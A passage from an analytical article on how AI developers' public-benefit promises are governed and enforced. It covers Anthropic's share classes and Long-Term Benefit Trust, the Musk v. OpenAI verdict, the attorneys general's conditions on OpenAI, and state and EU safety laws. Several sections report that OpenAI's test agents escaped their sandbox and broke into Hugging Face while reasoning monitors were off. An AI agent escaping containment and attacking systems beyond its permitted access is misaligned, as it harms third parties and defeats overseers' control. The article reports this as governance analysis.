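| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | No | OpenAI and its non-profit, which dropped it in 2025 | The non-profit's board | Everything above investors' limits | Complete |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Yes, to the Foundation | The company can't do so alone | The Foundation's board and state attorneys general | No fixed yearly minimum | Almost complete |
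| Anthropic founders' pledges | No | Each founder | Nobody | No deadline | Complete until a founder sells |
| Anthropic's donation match | Yes, once a charity has the shares | Nobody, after that point | The charity that receives them | Depends on the charity | Complete until the charity sells |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Only to a subsidiary | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board | None until the board sets one | Complete |

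At $120 each, the Fund's shares are worth about $102 billion. If Anthropic moved them to an independent body, its arrangement would be much more like OpenAI's. Until then, the OpenAI Foundation has the stronger claim to its assets, even though OpenAI reached this arrangement by weakening its original promise.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's board decides what happens to the Fund, so the Fund's safety depends on how trustworthy the board is. The company has five classes of shares, which separate financial rights from voting rights.

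| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders' jointly owned company, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
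| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus the Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' special share is recent. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve it before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

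This protects Anthropic from investors who would rather it skipped a safety measure or kept the Fund's money, but it doesn't protect the public from the founders. They have less to gain personally from a higher share price if they intend to keep only a fifth of their shares, but that depends on the same revocable pledges.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be a check on the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted one because being a public benefit corporation doesn't make its directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, they wouldn't lose funding by slowing the company down.

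The Trust has five seats, one of them empty in late October. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke therefore has first-hand experience of the independence that economists recommend. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

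The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it hasn't always filled all four seats. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, as loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

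The Trust also gets advance notice of certain major decisions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions. According to loops, it would have to do this through the directors it elects, who would need to be willing to resist the founders.

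### Who can overrule the Trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But in 2023 Anthropic said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. It called this a failsafe, because the arrangement was an experiment. The exact majorities were in the trust agreement, which was still not public in early October 2026.

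If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together, the employees' Class E shares presumably exist partly to make that possible. A founder who wanted to remove the Trust would then have to persuade the other founders and much of the staff. That is a real obstacle, especially since many people joined the company because of its mission. But employees also own shares, and the Trust might one day cost them a great deal of money.

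Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take its trustees to court. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to exist for a goal instead of for particular people. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, but members of the public, whom the goal is meant to help, can't.

For now, the founders also help choose directors, but the Trust's own share has no expiry date, so its influence should grow when they leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic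 has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who isn't committed to its mission obtains the Trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit purpose. The public would then be relying on the balancing duty that Anthropic created the Trust to strengthen.

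## Courts and regulators: who can enforce an AI developer's promise

A duty to balance profit against the public good does little for the public unless somebody can enforce it in court, and members of the public can't. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people simply because they would benefit from its stated purpose. Someone injured by an AI system can sue over the injury, but not over the developer's failure to benefit humanity. That leaves donors, state attorneys general, shareholders and regulators, each of whom has to prove something different.

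### A donor's case: Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was purely a non-profit. In August 2024, after founding a competitor, xAI, he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court, alleging that they had abandoned the purpose he had funded.

Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it uses an ordinary gift. Musk therefore had to prove that his donations had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use property for a particular charitable purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to immediately block OpenAI's restructuring, but Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to block it if Musk proved at trial that the trust existed.

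In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked the judge to reject four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The case went to trial anyway, and the jury's verdict covered the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. Musk wanted as much as $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed from the board, and the for-profit structure undone.

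After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his suit was on time only if the claim arose no earlier than about August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

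Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), but the jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late and didn't reach the other questions on their form. The verdict therefore doesn't clear OpenAI of breaking its promise or establish that a donor with the same evidence who sued in time would win.

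Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and if Musk won, the case would probably just go back to the trial court to decide the questions the jury skipped.

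The time limit for suing makes long-term promises hard to enforce, because companies tend to abandon them in stages. A donor who sues at the first stage may be told that nothing has gone wrong yet, but by the time there is clear proof, the deadline may have passed.

### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can enforce a charity's promises without having donated to it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Only Delaware's voters elect the attorney general, so most of these beneficiaries have no say in who represents them.

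OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pushed for changes, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, identified several limits of these conditions.

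| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | This lasts only while the non-profit keeps its special shares. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in a year, by a two-thirds vote |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | Nobody has published a full account of which decisions this covers |
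| The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds allow | An unpublished document sets out its detailed powers |
| Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors must not sit on the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control or mission | The state gets time to go to court, but no veto |
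| The company publishes a yearly report on progress towards its mission | The agreement doesn't specify what the report must contain |

The conditions in OpenAI's agreement with California are much stronger than a public pledge. OpenAI signed the agreement, can't end it without the state's consent, and accepted that a San Francisco court would settle any disputes. The company's directors must also put the mission first on safety, while directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against other interests, such as shareholders' profits.

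The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep publishing its Charter, which contains its old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. OpenAI would risk a dispute with California if it deleted the document. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't.

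An attorney general can have interests other than humanity's. The first condition in California's agreement with OpenAI is that the company keep its headquarters in the state, and the agreement's introduction mentions the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings. A state that wants a company to stay has a reason to be lenient with it. But California sued OpenAI a year later, so wanting the company to stay evidently doesn't rule out legal action.

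### The first year under the conditions

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence emerged at the Musk trial, where Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed on two occasions and had met no resistance. He said its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models were delayed or why, but his testimony is still evidence that the committee can delay a model.

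OpenAI met the condition on directors in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board but not the company's. With his appointment, two of the non-profit's eleven directors were not on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent".

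The hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), agents had crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Resuming the tests was a safety decision, so if it reached the directors, they could consider only the mission. Outsiders don't know whether it did, or whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation, but the members are part-time and have no publicly known staff for the job.

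Even with full records, it would be hard to prove that a director had thought about profit. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it doesn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), expects this wording to make the boards hard to hold accountable. A director who wanted a quick release could argue, perhaps sincerely, that humanity would benefit from having the model sooner.

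OpenAI says in its account of the restructuring that the Foundation controls the business and keeps the mission at its centre. Critics who disagree can do little except ask the attorneys general to act, as the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has repeatedly done. In *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, Russell reported the coalition's request for an investigation into a contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which some of OpenAI's leaders own shares. The coalition can't force the state to investigate or enforce the agreement on its own.

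### Shareholders and the duty to balance

Shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for breaching their balancing duty. To do so, they must together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if that is less than 2%.

For companies this large, the two thresholds are far apart. A 2% stake in OpenAI, which is unlisted, would cost about $17 billion, based on the $852 billion value AP reported in May 2026. At Anthropic, which is listed, $2 million buys about 16,700 shares at $120 each, roughly a millionth of the company. A charity could buy that many shares and go to court on the public's behalf.

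A charity that sued Anthropic's directors for balancing competing interests badly would probably lose. A director who makes an informed decision, with no personal conflict of interest, has satisfied the duty to balance those interests unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would have approved the decision. If the board released a model two months early because it feared losing customers, after reading a report that put the chance of a serious accident at 2%, many sensible people might disagree, but the charity would have to show that no sensible person could have made that decision. If there was no conflict of interest, Delaware law also presumes that getting the balance wrong wasn't bad faith or disloyalty, which makes it very hard to win damages from the directors personally.

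The law is more useful to directors who already want to keep a promise. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that the directors' duty to shareholders left them little choice but to accept, even if they thought he would run it badly. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed the harm to the public and refused.

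A company can also change its stated benefit. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the voting shares to approve dropping a public benefit, but since 2020 the default has been an ordinary majority. The board has to propose the change first, and the company's charter can set a stricter rule. Under OpenAI's charter, the company can't change its mission without the non-profit's approval. Where a few founders hold most of the votes, as at Anthropic, the default rule would give other shareholders little say, so the board's independence matters a great deal.

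Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide that independence, but according to Ortutay, it can choose only three of the seven directors by itself. A fourth needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control. Gadinis therefore doubts that the Trust could always replace a majority of the board if it disagreed with them.

### What investors can do about a false statement

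When a company sells shares to the public, investors who buy them can sue if its registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, contains an important falsehood or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Suppose an investor buys shares at the offer price of $83, and the price falls to $60 after it emerges that the company lied about its security. The investor could claim up to $23 a share, unless the company proved that something else caused the fall. This gives the company a strong reason to be accurate about existing facts, such as how many shares the Public Benefit Fund holds.

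Securities law does much less to enforce promises. A promise isn't a false statement just because the company later breaks it. The investor would have to show that the company never intended to keep it, or had left out something that made it misleading when it was made. Careful wording removes most of the company's remaining legal risk. Anthropic described its founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, so an investor could hardly claim to have been misled if a founder revoked one. Its filing also says, in a passage Ortutay quotes, "We strive to help bring humanity safely" into the era of transformative AI, and nobody could prove that the company hadn't tried. Google included its motto, "Don't be evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and that wasn't binding either.

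Investors are also the wrong people to enforce these promises, because they often gain when a company breaks them. The share price probably won't fall if the founders keep their money, and it might rise if the company drops an expensive safeguard. Any damages go to the investors, not the public. The main benefit of a public listing may be information, since Gadinis expects a listed company to face many more questions about its conduct and to answer more of them.

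### California's deception case

Consumer protection law is more promising because it can apply to public statements that aren't part of any contract. California's unfair competition law forbids business practices that are likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anybody relied on the statement or lost money. A court can order the company to stop and can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The court has some freedom in how it counts violations. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

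On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI under this law over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also relies on public nuisance law, which lets the state act against a danger to the community whether or not the company promised anything. California named as defendants both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that is meant to supervise it.

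Some of the facts are undisputed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had carried out the attack, and it has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

The remaining claims are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. California claims that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it knew its testing environment was flawed and had removed safeguards from the models. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and either ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It is unclear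 how serious these incidents were, because both a brief escape and a break-in at another company could count as losing control.

If California wins, developers will have good reason to describe their safeguards accurately. But the case concerns what OpenAI claimed to be doing already, and deception law is weaker against a company that openly changes its mind. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for example, it announced the change, so anyone who read the new policy knew the promise no longer applied. A state could still argue that the earlier promise had been misleading, but it would have to show that the company gave a false impression when it made the promise.

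Other authorities are investigating too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that several states had asked OpenAI for information and that the company was cooperating. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has responded to the criticism partly by allowing outside assessments. On the day California sued, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four independent groups had begun to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring.

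### Laws that make a safety framework binding

California, New York and the European Union have gone further and made safety frameworks a legal duty for the largest developers.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which matters because outsiders rarely know when a company has broken its own rules.

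SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its current promise secretly, but the developer can still replace that promise with a weaker one. It can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, and if the change is significant, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain its reasons. This requirement is weaker than Anthropic's first scaling policy, which committed the company to publishing changes before acting on them.

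New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature had passed a stricter bill that would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, so it now mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

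The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can't remove this duty by changing their own policies. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and send each new version to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to comply with the law in some other way.

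| Law | Can the developer rewrite its framework? | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes major changes and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | No penalty publicly known |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but it must still reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026 |

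The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Lévesque cites a filing in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million about every twelve minutes. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, by contrast, would be about $1.3 billion at that rate, which a board would have to take seriously. Only the attorneys general can seek penalties under the two state laws, so the public again has to rely on an official to act.

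The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may well have intended that narrower meaning. But a developer that writes its own rules can benefit from unclear wording, because it makes a violation hard for a regulator to prove.

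### Could the federal government override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many of those laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so those laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress replaces them. The Senate had shown little support for overriding state laws in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

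A federal law could strengthen these promises if it set one demanding national standard. But if it removed the states' rules without replacing them, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States. California might still be able to bring cases like the one over Hugging Face, because that case relied on laws that apply to every business, but this would depend on how Congress worded the federal law.

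Uncertainty about whether state laws will last makes them less useful for long-term commitments. A developer that complies with SB 53 today can't assure the public that the law will still impose the same duties in 2035. A duty that the company had also accepted in a contract or its corporate charter would be more likely to survive a change in the law.

### Does liability make developers promise less?

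In May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's accusation, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Its older Preparedness Framework remained in place. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that OpenAI promised less in the new one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
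| Models that reach a critical level of danger | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | Work with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

This is the clearest evidence so far that developers promise less when the law can hold them to it. OpenAI made two sets of promises about the same dangers, and the set it wrote for regulators is weaker. However, the comparison comes from OpenAI's critics, and the timing doesn't prove that the accusation caused the change. OpenAI may have wanted a document that matched the laws' requirements and left out its broader ambitions. Anthropic also keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its voluntary scaling policy.

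Employers responded to ERISA similarly, by offering fewer traditional pensions, although they had other reasons too. If OpenAI would have dropped the broader promises under pressure anyway, the public has lost little by having a narrower set that a state can enforce. OpenAI also hasn't withdrawn the older framework, and in August 2026 it paused some work on a model called Astra as the model approached the critical level for cyber abilities.

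The danger of having two documents, though, is that a company can cite the ambitious one to the public and the modest one to a regulator. California's deception case suggests one answer, which is that a state can still sue if the ambitious version misleads people about what the company does. The EU's approach suggests another, which is to set the minimum by law. Promising less then doesn't reduce what a developer owes, so the developer has less to gain from cautious drafting.

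After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in support of adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. A company that expects to adopt a safeguard anyway has a good reason to want its rivals bound by it too. OpenAI gave up very little by asking, but if California agreed, OpenAI could no longer drop those safeguards by editing its own framework.
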